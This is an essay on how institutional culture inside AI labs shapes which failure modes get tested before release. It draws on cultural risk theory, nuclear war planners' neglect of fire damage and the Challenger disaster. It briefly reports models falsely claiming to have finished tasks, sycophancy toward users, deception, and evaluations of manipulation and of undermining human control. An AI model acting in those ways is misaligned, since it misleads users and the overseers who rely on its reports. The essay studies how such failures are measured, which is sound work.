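# How institutional culture within AI labs shapes which failure modes get measured

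## How an AI company decides what to test

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon, test each new model before they release it. They test for some failure modes, or ways an AI system can go wrong or do harm, but not others. A developer might score every model on how much it could help someone make a known chemical weapon, but not on how readily it encourages a lonely user to drop their friends. Developers choose what to test partly because some harms are worse than others or easier to count. Their choices may also reflect institutional culture, the shared assumptions, habits and categories that an organisation's members use to decide what counts as a problem and what counts as evidence. How much each factor contributes is an open question.

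### Testing before a release

An evaluation is a repeatable test of a model that yields a score or a judgement. The simplest kind is a file of prompts and a rule for grading the replies. In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) describe how testers pick a target, such as a risk of harm, turn it into something they can observe and count, and then measure it. What they count is a proxy for the harm, and the gap between the two is easy to forget. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) points out that a model's skill at spotting errors planted by testers in published laboratory protocols is only indirect evidence that it could help a user rescue a failed experiment.

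Testing starts well before the public sees a model. Developers save snapshots during training and test several of them, sometimes including a "helpful-only" version that lacks safeguards and so shows what the underlying model can do. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three ways of checking alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend): fixed sets of tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Developers usually release a model to their own staff before they release it to customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a 24-hour review that the company held before giving its employees wide access to an early version, a precaution it had not taken with earlier models.

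A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, giving its test results and known risks. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the companies that publish them; Google mostly issues "model cards". They can be long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, runs past 200 pages. It covers seven areas:

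- the risks in the company's safety framework (its written policy naming the severe risks it tracks and what it will do when a model reaches a set level)
- cyberattack
- harmful requests
- the misuse and hijacking of agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves
- alignment
- the model's own possible welfare
- capabilities

Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. This is called first-party evaluation, meaning testing by a model's developer, as opposed to third-party evaluation by anyone else. Most testing is first-party, so the company that develops a model usually also picks the tests, runs them and reports the results.

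### Why most results cannot stop a launch

Most of these results are advisory, meaning they inform a decision without settling it. A launch-blocking test can by itself stop or delay a release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) distinguished tests for direct harm by malicious users, which could block a launch, from tests for deception and invented facts, which were mostly used to track progress. The best-known blocking tests come from safety frameworks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. Under Amazon's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), senior leaders review the tests of a model's safeguards as part of a "go/no-go decision".

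A test that can block a release needs a threshold, and someone has to justify it. For most scores, no company has set one. New models also tend to improve in some respects and get worse in others, so few would be released if any decline could block a launch. Mythos 5.1, for example, falsely claimed to have finished a task less often than its predecessors, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

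Even when a company has set a threshold, people decide whether a model has crossed it. OpenAI's leadership can reject its internal safety advisers' recommendations. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of a later Anthropic card, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data on biological risk but then settles the threshold by intuition, without making clear what number would have triggered it. Mowshowitz adds that the decisions are mostly good. Judgement can also make a company stricter. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release although its framework did not require this. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, and that its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

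### Five steps from a worry to a measurement

Before a failure mode can hold up a launch, it has to get through roughly five steps.

1. Someone notices the failure and gives it a name. Until then one tester may complain that a model gushes and another that it caves in, and nobody adds the complaints together.
2. The named failure enters an official list, such as a safety framework or a usage policy, and some team becomes responsible for it.
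3. Researchers build a scored test, which means choosing a proxy.
4. The company runs the test on every new model, so that people can see a score getting worse.
5. The company gives the result the power to block a release.

Many worries about AI never lead to a test. Rauh and colleagues gathered more than 200 safety evaluations from 2018 through 2023 and sorted them into six broad areas of risk, from toxic content to socioeconomic and environmental harm. They found very few tests for several of these risks. A company may also report a concern publicly without turning it into a score. Anthropic added an "Impressions" section to the Mythos Preview card, made up largely of striking outputs that staff had collected, because formal evaluations often miss the subtler parts of a model's character.

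### Four kinds of absence

Some harms go untested because nobody has noticed them. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that, during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, it saw failures that its existing pre-release tests had not captured. It paused access and built what it calls "incident-derived evaluations". In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), Yu, Engelmann and colleagues sorted 210 benchmarks, which are shared tests for comparing models. Of these, 170 check for familiar risks with preset triggers, and only two deal with wholly unforeseen behaviour.

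People at AI companies notice some harms but do not test for them. OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy, a model's tendency to put pleasing or agreeing with users ahead of the truth or their interests, for some time before April 2025, but the company had no pre-launch test for it. Yu and colleagues found only five benchmarks that cover problems already well documented elsewhere in machine learning, such as uneven harm to vulnerable groups.

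A company may also run a test and keep the result to itself. Outsiders can say least about this kind of absence, because they may not know a test was run if the company never mentions it. With a redaction, readers can at least see that something was withheld. In its April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic redacted some passages, showed them to technical employees and promised to show them to some external reviewers, who would comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

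Finally, a company can publish a result and not act on it. One of Anthropic's tests measures how well a model runs an influence campaign. The version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because models seemed to score too high for the test to distinguish between them, and because the targets were simulated people. These reasons are fair, but Anthropic knew the targets were simulated before it ran the test, and it is unclear what score it would have considered conclusive.

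A reader who has only the system card can spot a published result that the company set aside. But if the card doesn't mention a harm, the reader can't tell whether the company failed to notice it, didn't test for it, or didn't publish the result. Finding out requires incident reports, accounts by former employees, or assessors with inside access.

### One model, two rates: an invented example

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model agrees with users too much. Two teams each build a reasonable proxy measure. The numbers in this example are made up.

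One team writes 500 factual questions. The model answers each one, a scripted user replies that the answer doesn't sound right, and the model answers again. The model gets 400 questions right at first, then abandons 32 (8%) of those correct answers.

The other team writes 200 messages in which a user describes a risky plan, such as stopping a prescribed medicine or putting all their savings into a cousin's restaurant, and asks for an opinion. A grader marks a reply as an endorsement if it encourages the plan without naming the main danger. The model endorses 76 of the plans (38%).

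Neither team has made a mistake. The model mostly keeps its factual answers under pushback but gives in when a hopeful person wants approval. If the company barred the release of any model with a rate above 10%, the choice of proxy would decide whether this one could ship. Smaller choices, such as which changes to count, matter too. Suppose the model also changed 60 of its 100 wrong answers under pushback. A tester who counted changes in either direction would get (32 + 60)/500, or 18.4%, from the same transcripts, and the model would fail the pushback test as well.

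A lab's statement that it tests for sycophancy tells readers little unless they know what the testers counted. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) surveys several benchmarks presented as measures of sycophancy. SYCON-Bench counts how many rounds of pushback it takes before a model concedes, ELEPHANT measures excessive protection of the user's self-image, and BrokenMath checks whether a model accepts a false premise in a proof. The paper cites a study in which a bare "are you sure?" flipped 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks, and another in which phrasing the user's input as a question instead of an assertion changed the score substantially. Results also vary by topic. In a study of people asking Claude for personal guidance, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and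 38% of those about spirituality.

### Culture and its rivals

Which of the two invented proxies would a company adopt? Institutional culture has three parts that could tip the choice.

Incentives are what the company and its employees stand to gain or lose from a finding, such as revenue, speed, a promotion or a publication. A product team may not welcome a score that falls whenever users are enjoying themselves. Disciplinary backgrounds shape what people accept as evidence. An engineer trained in machine learning may trust the 500 questions because they have an answer key, while a clinical psychologist may think the risky plans are much closer to the actual harm. Shared categories are the lists, job titles and report headings people use to sort harms. If the company files wrong answers under "accuracy" and has no heading for bad encouragement, only the pushback test fits an existing category.

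Incentives are part of culture to the extent that people come to see what the firm rewards as a normal part of their job, though one could object that incentives belong to economics instead. A definition this broad makes culture easy to find everywhere, so cultural explanations need to be tested against others.

The most obvious factor is difficulty of measurement. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. The pushback test is also easier to grade than the risky plans, so an engineer might prefer it for that reason and not because of training. But difficulty alone does not keep a subject out. Anthropic gives a whole part of its system cards to model welfare, though it describes itself as deeply uncertain about how to investigate it. Difficulty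 is also a weak excuse when a company does not use a workable test that outsiders have built.

A company might instead test for the worst harms first. To check this, someone has to rank harms by severity, and the lab culture being studied may itself shape that ranking. Existing tests help little, since Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of their 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and that 14 of those give principled grounds for the levels. A company's own statements are better evidence, because if it calls a harm severe and still has no test for it, severity cannot explain why the test is missing.

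Cost is also a serious alternative to culture as an explanation for what a company tests. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. That figure covers monitoring rather than tests, but it gives a sense of scale. The effects of cost and researchers' training can be hard to separate. Rauh and colleagues found that most safety evaluations look at a model's output in isolation and that few study people using the system. Computer scientists might prefer this approach, but studies with human subjects are also slow and expensive. If a company skipped a cheap test but paid for an expensive one aimed at a similarly serious harm, cost would be unlikely to explain the choice.

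Published documents can help show which tests a company runs because of legal duty. OpenAI has a *Frontier Governance Framework* alongside its own Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI (2026) wrote the governance document to show how its practices fit emerging law, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. If a commitment goes beyond what those laws require, they cannot be the reason for it. Similarly, if a company ran a test for years before the harm appeared in any law, the test did not begin as compliance.

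Comparing companies gets around some of these problems. If two firms have similar models and are subject to the same laws, but only one tests for a given harm, then difficulty and legal duty are poor explanations of the difference. A test that a company has run and then dropped is more informative, because the company has shown that it can measure the harm and has already done most of the work of building the test. It may have dropped the test for innocent reasons. The test may have saturated, a better one may have replaced it, the law may have changed, or a fix may have made the harm rare. Each of these should leave some trace in old scores, later system cards or the law itself. If there is no such trace, people at the company probably stopped regarding the harm as theirs to measure.

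## 1970 to the 1990s: why groups fear different dangers

The British anthropologist Mary Douglas spent decades studying why groups fear different dangers, a question that includes why people in one organisation treat a harm as their problem when people in another ignore it. With the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, she developed the cultural theory of risk, which holds that people pay most attention to the dangers that help keep their own kind of group going. The theory grew out of African ethnography and the American dispute over nuclear power.

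### Choosing what to fear

Douglas's *A History of Grid and Group Cultural Theory*, a lecture from the last years of her life, traces the theory to her work on dirt. In *Purity and Danger* (1966) she had argued that people everywhere feel disgust at things that don't fit their categories. The sociologist Basil Bernstein told her this was too sweeping. He gave the example of a painter so absorbed in a picture that he relieves himself in the studio sink with the coffee mugs in it, and minds disorder only on the palette and the canvas. Douglas concluded that some groups need strict categories more than others do. In *Natural Symbols* (1970) she tried to explain the difference by how people organise their work and social life.

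*Risk and Culture* (1982), by Douglas and Wildavsky, applied this idea to danger. They argued that most people can't keep most dangers in mind, so guarding against some means neglecting others. For example, the Lele of Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) suffered from fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites, but according to a 1982 review in The New York Review of Books, they singled out just three dangers for worry and intervention: barrenness, bronchitis and lightning. Americans' popular causes don't match the biggest risks to Americans either.

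Douglas and Wildavsky argue that people choose which dangers to fear based on what protects their group's way of life, since severity doesn't settle the choice. The Hima, cattle herders in Uganda, believed that a person who had eaten vegetables had to fast for twelve hours and be purged before drinking milk, or the cows would suffer. This rule kept the herders apart from the farmers who lived among them and competed for their land. The Hima also believed that cattle would sicken if women touched them, which kept men's and women's work separate.

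People also use dangers to blame others. Tansey and O'Riordan (1999), in *Cultural theory and risk*, repeat an example from the book: bad water was a constant danger in fourteenth-century Europe, but it became a political issue only when people accused Jews of poisoning the wells. Douglas developed the point in *Risk and Blame* (1992), where she argued that modern talk of risk serves much the same purpose as talk of taboo and sin did elsewhere. After an accident, people first ask whose fault it was. She thought the main difference was that taboos tend to protect the community, while talk of risk tends to protect individuals from other people.

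Blame might also help explain why OpenAI let its tests for malicious use block a launch, but not its tests for deception. Much of the blame for malicious use goes to the user, who is outside the company, but when a model deceives an ordinary customer, it is harder to blame anyone but the developer. This fits Douglas's argument, though misuse may also be more severe or easier to grade.

*How Institutions Think* (1986) examined why such choices last. Spickard, in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*, describes it as a general account of the social origin of ideas. In her lecture, Douglas says that a person on their own can easily change an opinion because no strong loyalties tie them to it. Ideas become hard to change once people have built institutions around them.

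### Grid and group

Douglas compared groups on two measures. *Group* is how much belonging to a bounded community controls a person's life. Someone who goes to church once a year is low on group, and a nun in a convent is very high. *Grid* is how much fixed rules and roles determine what a person may do. Douglas illustrates it with two kinds of family that Bernstein had described. In the kind that is higher on grid, the youngest child goes to bed first, without discussion. In the other, each child negotiates a bedtime and can demand reasons.

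Combining high and low values of the two measures gives four types of social setting. Douglas later called the hierarchical type "positional", the egalitarian type a "sect" or "enclave", and the fatalist type "isolates". The predictions in the last column come mostly from a summary in *Integrating sociological and psychological approaches to public perceptions of environmental risks* (Marris, Langford and O'Riordan, 1996).

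| Type | Grid | Group | Typical setting | Dangers people should stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | High | High | A bureaucracy | Threats to social order, such as crime |
| Individualist | Low | Low | A market | Threats to free dealing, such as regulation |
| Egalitarian | Low | High | A sect or protest group | Global, irreversible or unfair harms, especially from large, secretive institutions |
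| Fatalist | High | Low | Prisoners, closely supervised servants | None in particular, since misfortune is a matter of luck |

The egalitarian prediction has the most detailed reasoning. A voluntary group of equals can't reward members with rank or order them to stay. Its only real punishment is expulsion, but it needs to keep its members. A terrible threat from outside gives them a reason to stick together, and the bigger the threat, the stronger the reason. Douglas and Wildavsky used this to explain why American environmentalism took off in the late 1960s and 1970s, when people were living longer than before.

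They also compared two sects with a common Anabaptist origin, the egalitarian Amish and the strictly hierarchical Hutterites. The Amish reject modern tools and favour nature cures, while the Hutterites buy the best equipment and send their sick to good clinics. The Amish split angrily when land ran short, whereas a Hutterite community divides in two when it reaches 150 people and draws lots to decide which half leaves. But two sects can differ in many ways besides grid and group. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books enjoyed the book's anecdotes but called its theoretical map "scanty and ill-tested".

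### The same radiation, different habits

Steve Rayner, a cultural theorist who worked with Douglas's categories, looked for these differences inside single institutions. In 1982 he ran a pilot study in a small sample of American hospitals, and he published it in 1986 as *Management of radiation hazards in hospitals*. Several occupations in a hospital work around the same radiation, so if they treat it differently, the physical hazard can't be the whole reason.

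Rayner found that they did behave differently. According to Tansey and O'Riordan, surgeons worked in a competitive, individualist culture, while the radiation protection officer worked in a hierarchical one with many prescribed rules.

This study is better evidence than the comparison of sects, because the groups shared an employer and a hazard. But it was a pilot in a few hospitals, and surgeons and radiation officers differ in more than grid and group. Surgeons have a patient to operate on and radiation officers have rules to enforce, and either fact could explain much of the difference without any theory of culture. The study does show that a single institution can contain several attitudes to one danger, so an AI company's product, security and research teams may not share one culture even though they share an employer.

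### What the surveys found

Karl Dake, a student of Wildavsky's, turned the theory into a questionnaire. Respondents said how much they agreed with statements about society, which gave them a score for each of the four outlooks. They then rated a list of risks. The results broadly matched the predictions. People with egalitarian views gave high ratings to technological and environmental risks, those with hierarchical views to social deviance, and those with individualist views to economic trouble. But the correlations were modest, and Dake's hierarchy and individualism scales overlapped heavily, which is a problem for a theory that treats them as opposed ways of life.

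Marris and colleagues tried again in the English city of Norwich. They interviewed 131 residents about thirteen risks, from nuclear power to microwave ovens, using questions adapted from Dake's. The strongest correlation between an outlook and a risk rating was 0.34, so a single outlook explained at most 11% of the variance in people's answers. Cultural theory as a whole explained at most 14%.

Still, 77 of 260 correlations were statistically significant, when chance alone would have produced about 13. The researchers had also made 25 predictions beforehand, and 18 held. The theory therefore partly predicted who fears what, but it left most of the disagreement between people unexplained.

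It did even worse at sorting people into types. Only 18 of 129 respondents scored above the midpoint on just one outlook: 14 egalitarians, three hierarchists, one individualist and no fatalists. Most respondents agreed with statements from several supposedly incompatible outlooks.

A rival approach from psychology did better. It asks people to rate the qualities of each hazard, such as how much dread it inspires or whether it will harm future generations. In the same survey, nine such ratings explained as much as 50% of the variance in the acceptability of one hazard, ozone depletion. The comparison is a bit unfair to cultural theory, because saying that a hazard fills you with dread is much closer to calling it unacceptable than expressing a general view about society is.

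The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg was also sceptical. Marris and colleagues later agreed with him that the evidence showed patterns of association rather than an underlying explanation of how people see risk.

The legal scholar Dan Kahan kept Douglas's two measures but used them to describe the worldviews of individuals. His *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* is part of a programme that uses psychology to explain how people's worldviews affect the way they perceive and process information about a danger. Douglas had doubted that anyone could combine cultural theory with psychology, joking in 1997 that a coalition between them "would be like going to heaven". Kahan's version suits surveys well but is less useful for explaining why an organisation would pick one danger over another.

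### The reply that surveys test the wrong thing

Defenders of the theory answer that it was never about individuals' attitudes. Tansey and O'Riordan argue that grid and group describe social settings, and that a questionnaire answered on a doorstep takes people out of those settings. O'Riordan had helped run the Norwich survey, so the reply comes partly from someone whose own results had been disappointing. But that doesn't make it wrong, and Douglas had objected to explaining society through individuals long before the survey.

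Cultural theorists disagree about how much of their outlook people carry from one setting to another. Douglas thought that people look for consistency, so someone from a hierarchical family will tend to choose a hierarchical job. Rayner thought that people "flit like butterflies from context to context" and change their arguments as they go. If Rayner is right, the weak survey results are no surprise. An engineer might argue like an individualist in a meeting about a launch date and like an egalitarian at a residents' meeting the same evening.

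The reply has a cost, though. If doorstep surveys can't count against the theory, its supporters need to say what could. Tansey and O'Riordan recommend detailed case studies, and admit that there were few of them. (Diane Vaughan and Lynn Eden studied American government organisations in this kind of detail, though with different theories.)

### Is the theory circular?

The theory can easily be applied circularly. An observer calls a campaign group egalitarian because its members talk about catastrophe and wicked corporations, then says they talk that way because the group is egalitarian. To avoid this, the observer has to measure the group's structure without looking at what its members fear. Jonathan Gross and Rayner proposed such measures in 1985, including how often members meet and what share of their time they spend in the group. They admitted that collecting the data would be extremely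 difficult.

Dake's surveys didn't solve the problem because they measured only people's outlooks. As Marris and colleagues point out, a full test has to identify four outlooks and four kinds of social relations, then show that each outlook goes with the right kind of relations. A survey like Dake's may find that people who dislike inequality also fear nuclear power, but both answers could reflect the same political attitude.

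Still, the theory isn't wholly circular, because some of its predictions have been wrong. In Norwich, four results were the opposite of what it predicted. For example, it predicted that individualists would fear war because war disrupts trade, but they worried about it less than others did. The researchers suggested that respondents were thinking of the war in the Balkans, which hardly affected the British economy. That may be true, but an explanation found after the result doesn't count as a success for the theory.

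The theory failed more seriously on sects. Douglas had assumed that their leaders worry above all about members leaving, but later research on small, egalitarian fundamentalist groups in Israel found that this worry hardly applied, because the wider society gave them money and moral support. She concluded that the egalitarian type needed a "restudy". This damages *Risk and Culture* in particular, because its explanation of environmentalists' fears depends on sects struggling to keep members.

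Even a good match between a group's structure and its fears would not show which came first. People who already fear a catastrophe may seek each other out and form a close-knit group. In an AI company, a team that worries about one kind of failure may have taught its members to worry, or it may have hired people who already did.

### Are the dangers real?

Critics also say the theory is relativist, meaning that it treats no account of danger as truer than another. Some of its followers invite this criticism. John Adams, for example, writes in a 2016 handbook chapter, also called *Risk and Culture*, that "all risk is perceived", because risk is about the future, which exists only in the imagination.

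The reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought Douglas and Wildavsky sometimes came close to this mistake. The reviewer pointed out that vegetables in a herder's stomach don't generally make cows ill, but most industrial pollutants do cause discomfort or disease. Real changes can also explain new fears. Americans had lived with nuclear weapons for decades when protest against them surged in the early 1980s, and the reviewer thought the new arms race explained the timing better than anthropology could.

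Douglas denied that she was a relativist. She accepted that dangers are real and said people had misread the phrase "social construction". She preferred "social construal", because people have to interpret evidence about any danger, real or not. Tansey and O'Riordan add that cultural theory doesn't dispute the technical methods for identifying hazards. The theory is about why people act on some hazards and not others.

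This defence works as long as the theory is limited to that question. A group may stress a danger because doing so holds the group together, and the danger may still be as bad as its members say. *Risk and Culture* often reads as if explaining environmentalists' fears were enough to show that they were exaggerated. Similarly, showing that a test suits an AI company's culture would not show that the harm it measures is minor.

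### Grid and group among AI developers

No published study appears to apply grid and group to the people who build AI systems. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) draws on the cultural theory of risk, but it sorts American adults by how they see AI's risks and benefits, then relates their views to concerns about driving safety. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) draws on interviews with 35 people at IBM who build AI agents. The interviews covered what made them aware of risks, what motivated them to act and what they were able to do, but the study did not test Douglas's theory.

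Without such a study, labelling one AI company hierarchical and another egalitarian would be guesswork, and probably circular, since the labels would come from the companies' public statements about risk. In a proper study, researchers would first record how fixed people's roles are in each team, who can overrule whom, and how much of their time members spend together. They would then predict which failures each team would want to measure, before looking at the tests that team runs.

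## 1990 to 2010: how organisations measure one danger and miss another

Mary Douglas's theory was about why groups fear different dangers. Between 1990 and 2010, several scholars studied what happens after an organisation has hired experts to measure a danger. In one especially detailed case, nuclear war planners spent half a century refining their predictions of blast damage without predicting fire damage. In another, NASA engineers measured the damage to a rocket seal on flight after flight and gradually came to accept it.

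### Blast without fire

A nuclear explosion over a city does much of its damage through a blast wave that crushes buildings and a pulse of heat that starts fires over a wide area almost simultaneously. These fires can merge into a mass fire, or firestorm. Hot air rises from the whole burning area, cooler air rushes in at hurricane force to replace it, and the wind feeds the fire. The Hiroshima bomb, which had the force of 15 kilotons (15,000 tons) of TNT, set off a mass fire that burned out 4.4 square miles within hours.

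In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), Lynn Eden, a historian of nuclear weapons at Stanford University, used declassified documents and interviews to examine why American war planners had left fires caused by nuclear weapons out of their calculations. The book opens with a 300-kiloton bomb exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon. According to *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004), a collection of declassified documents on the subject, the fire would cover 40 to 65 square miles, a much larger area than the blast would destroy.

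The size of the omission is uncertain. Eden wrote in the American Physical Society's *Physics & Society* (2005) that fire from weapons of about 100 kilotons or more would usually do damage two to five times farther out than blast. Because area grows with the square of distance, that implies 4 to 25 times the area. But Eden has also offered a "very conservative" estimate that firestorms double the damage, which would need a radius only about 1.4 times as large.

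### How the planners became blast specialists

Before the Second World War, American air planners committed to precision bombing, which meant hitting particular factories, bridges and headquarters with high explosive. The British came to prefer bombing whole districts, and soon saw the value of incendiaries. American bombers also burned Japanese cities, but the analysts who chose targets still mainly wanted to know how much blast would knock down a given structure.

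After the Second World War, the US Strategic Bombing Survey examined Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Harold Brode, a physicist who spent decades studying nuclear weapons, later reviewed its findings. In a letter to Physics Today (2005), he wrote that the surveyors documented the fires in detail but were sometimes annoyed that fire made the blast damage harder to assess.

By the early 1950s Air Force analysts had assigned "vulnerability numbers" to types of target, which they used to predict blast damage. The system relied on civil engineers such as Nathan Newmark of the University of Illinois, who understood how structures respond to force but had no training in predicting fire. Brode also spent the first few decades of his career on blast.

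The weapons tests separated blast from fire. Before a 1953 test in Nevada, the testers made a wooden house highly fire-resistant to see what blast alone would do to it. John Lewis (2005), who had worked on nuclear tests since 1951, recalled in *Book Review on Fire*, a letter to *Physics Today*, that engineers ran their ignition experiments separately to avoid "unwanted synergy". As results from these plain test structures replaced the data from Japanese buildings, engineers paid less attention to fire. Isolating one effect at a time is good experimental practice, but nobody combined the effects afterwards.

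Eden calls the resulting outlook a "blast damage frame". An organisational frame is an organisation's settled view of which problems count and what solutions are allowed. A frame lasts because money and staff go to the problems the organisation already knows how to solve. Each improvement in blast prediction made it seem that blast was predictable by nature and fire was not.

Senior people did object. In November 1960 George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's science adviser, told the president that the planners had used blast as their only measure of damage and neglected fire. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, wrote that there would certainly be many firestorms. The defence secretary, Thomas Gates, worried that counting only blast might make the military ask for too many weapons. But Eisenhower's term was about to end, and in June 1961 the planning staff concluded that firestorms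 "may or may not occur" and kept leaving them out.

### Why fire prediction was nearly adopted

In the late 1970s Brode and a small team at Pacific-Sierra Research began developing a way to predict fire damage. The Federal Emergency Management Agency paid for some of the early work, and then the Defense Nuclear Agency did. More money came after 1983, when scientists began to argue publicly about "nuclear winter", the possibility that smoke from burning cities would cool the planet.

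Researchers who thought firestorms were unpredictable had tended to model fire spreading from place to place, so small local differences could change the result. Brode's team treated the burning city as one large system. They argued that so many fires starting at once would create their own winds, so local details would matter much less. In 1983 Brode and his colleague Richard Small wrote that fire predictions could be as reliable as blast predictions. By the early 1990s the team and military planners had calculated the combined damage from blast and fire to 50 sample targets and then to 300, and had shown how to add fire to the existing vulnerability numbers.

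The government nearly adopted the method in early 1991 but shelved it by the end of that year, though Eden elsewhere dates the decision to 1992. The Cold War was ending, and Brode's team could not convince senior officers that the change was feasible or necessary. Vice-Admiral Michael Colley, the deputy director of the planning staff, told Eden that "fire is gravy." He doubted that fire was predictable and also thought the planners had no need to predict it.

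Colley's view makes some sense for a planner who must guarantee that a target is destroyed. If blast is enough to destroy it, fire only adds to the damage, and leaving fire out is the cautious choice. But leaving it out is incautious when estimating how many weapons a country needs or how many people an attack would kill. In May 2002, when American officials wanted to warn India and Pakistan about the consequences of a nuclear war, they had an intelligence estimate of 12 million deaths. According to Eden's article for the American Physical Society, the estimate left out deaths from mass fire.

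### A hostile review, and Eden's other critics

In a *Physics Today* review of Eden's *Whole World on Fire*, the physicist Peter Zimmerman (2005) accused Eden of imagining a government conspiracy to hide the effects of fire, and blamed secrecy, pressure and inertia instead. He also argued that blast had destroyed a far larger area of Hiroshima than fire had, and that nobody could calculate mass fires reliably until the 1980s.

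Eden replied that she had argued against the idea of a conspiracy, and that Zimmerman had got the size and height of her imaginary bomb wrong. Zimmerman (2005), in *Book Review on Fire*, apologised for the error and conceded that perhaps he should not have said she saw a conspiracy, but maintained that a burst at about 5,000 feet would have made a fairer comparison with Hiroshima. Lewis wrote that there had been no conspiracy, since he would have had a role in it, but that he could see how his colleagues had lapsed into "group-think".

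The inertia Zimmerman describes is very close to Eden's organisational frame, so the two disagreed less about the planners' habits than the tone of the review suggests. His point about the lack of reliable calculations is a more serious challenge to Eden's account.

The historian of technology Thomas Hughes (2006) suggested other motives in *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire*. Planners may have found firestorms too horrible to think about, he wrote, or feared that the public would turn against nuclear weapons. Eden (2006) answered in *Response to My Critics* that she had considered both ideas and found no particular sensitivity about fire among the planners. She allowed that a study of higher-ranking officers might find more.

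The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson thought Eden should not have taken Brode's side on the physics, which other specialists disputed. Eden replied that Brode and the physicist Theodore Postol had convinced her, but acknowledged that they could be wrong. Gusterson also wanted to know what British and Russian planners had done. Eden agreed that this was perhaps the most important next step. She had asked a few retired Russian generals but got no clear answer. If planners in countries with different bombing traditions also left out fire, American doctrine would be a much weaker explanation for the omission.

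### Was fire harder to predict?

Fire probably was harder to predict than blast, and may still be. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) cites older work that gives four conditions under which firestorms can occur:

- at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre
- half the structures in the area burning at once
- wind below 3.6 metres per second
- a burning area of at least 1.3 square kilometres

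It also cites an estimate that American cities hold only 14 to 21 kilograms of fuel per square metre, and the committee says that models of how fire spreads often predict poorly. The committee was studying smoke and climate, not military targets, and it notes that other kinds of large fire start more easily. Even so, its findings do not fit well with Eden's claim that mass fire would follow almost any nuclear explosion over a city or suburb.

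But planners accepted uncertainty about blast. A 1990 guide for the Defense Nuclear Agency, which Eden cites, warned that predictions of blast range could be off by up to 30% in either direction. Planners could have used a similarly rough estimate for fire. By leaving fire out, they in effect assumed it would add no damage, which was plainly wrong for a city.

The planners' earlier choices also caused some of the difficulty. They could learn little about fire from fireproofed houses, and the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere ruled out new large-scale experiments. Brode thought the military could have added fire predictions to its targeting in 1948, 1954 or 1958. He is not a neutral witness, but nobody had put comparable effort into finding out whether it could be done.

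Difficulty may therefore explain only why fire was missing from the first war plans, whereas the blast frame explains why the planners did so little about the gap for thirty years. They also had little reason to notice their mistake, since without a nuclear war nobody could compare the predictions with the result. Spencer Bakich points out in a review of *Whole World on Fire* that organisations find it especially hard to change when failing to change brings no immediate penalty.

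### Challenger: a danger that everyone had measured

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of the shuttle's booster rockets.

For years before the Challenger accident, NASA engineers had been finding eroded O-rings after flights, measuring the erosion and reporting it to their superiors. The presidential commission that investigated the accident blamed a flawed decision process and managers who failed to pass information upwards. The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996, reissued in 2015). She called it the normalization of deviance, the process by which people in an organisation come to accept a known warning sign as normal.

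Vaughan found that NASA repeated the same sequence. Engineers saw a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, officially accepted the risk, and launched again. The next time, they judged the new damage against what they had accepted before. The original design allowed for no erosion, but each decision moved the standard a little further from that design.

*System Effects*, Vaughan's later chapter on NASA's accidents, describes why the warnings were easy for engineers to discount at the time. Some were mixed, because a flight with little or no damage might follow one with damage, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Eventually the damage became so frequent that engineers took it as a sign that the joint was behaving as expected.

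A run of successes can be weak evidence of safety, though every safe return seemed to confirm that they were right. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before *Challenger* was lost. If each launch had carried a 4% chance of disaster, there would still have been a 38% chance of 24 safe flights (0.96²⁴).

Vaughan also blamed the pressure to keep launching. NASA's funding from Congress depended partly on meeting its schedule. The agency grounded the shuttle for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it would not stop for a thorough study of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. The day before the launch, engineers warned that the cold might harm the seals, but they had too little data to persuade the managers.

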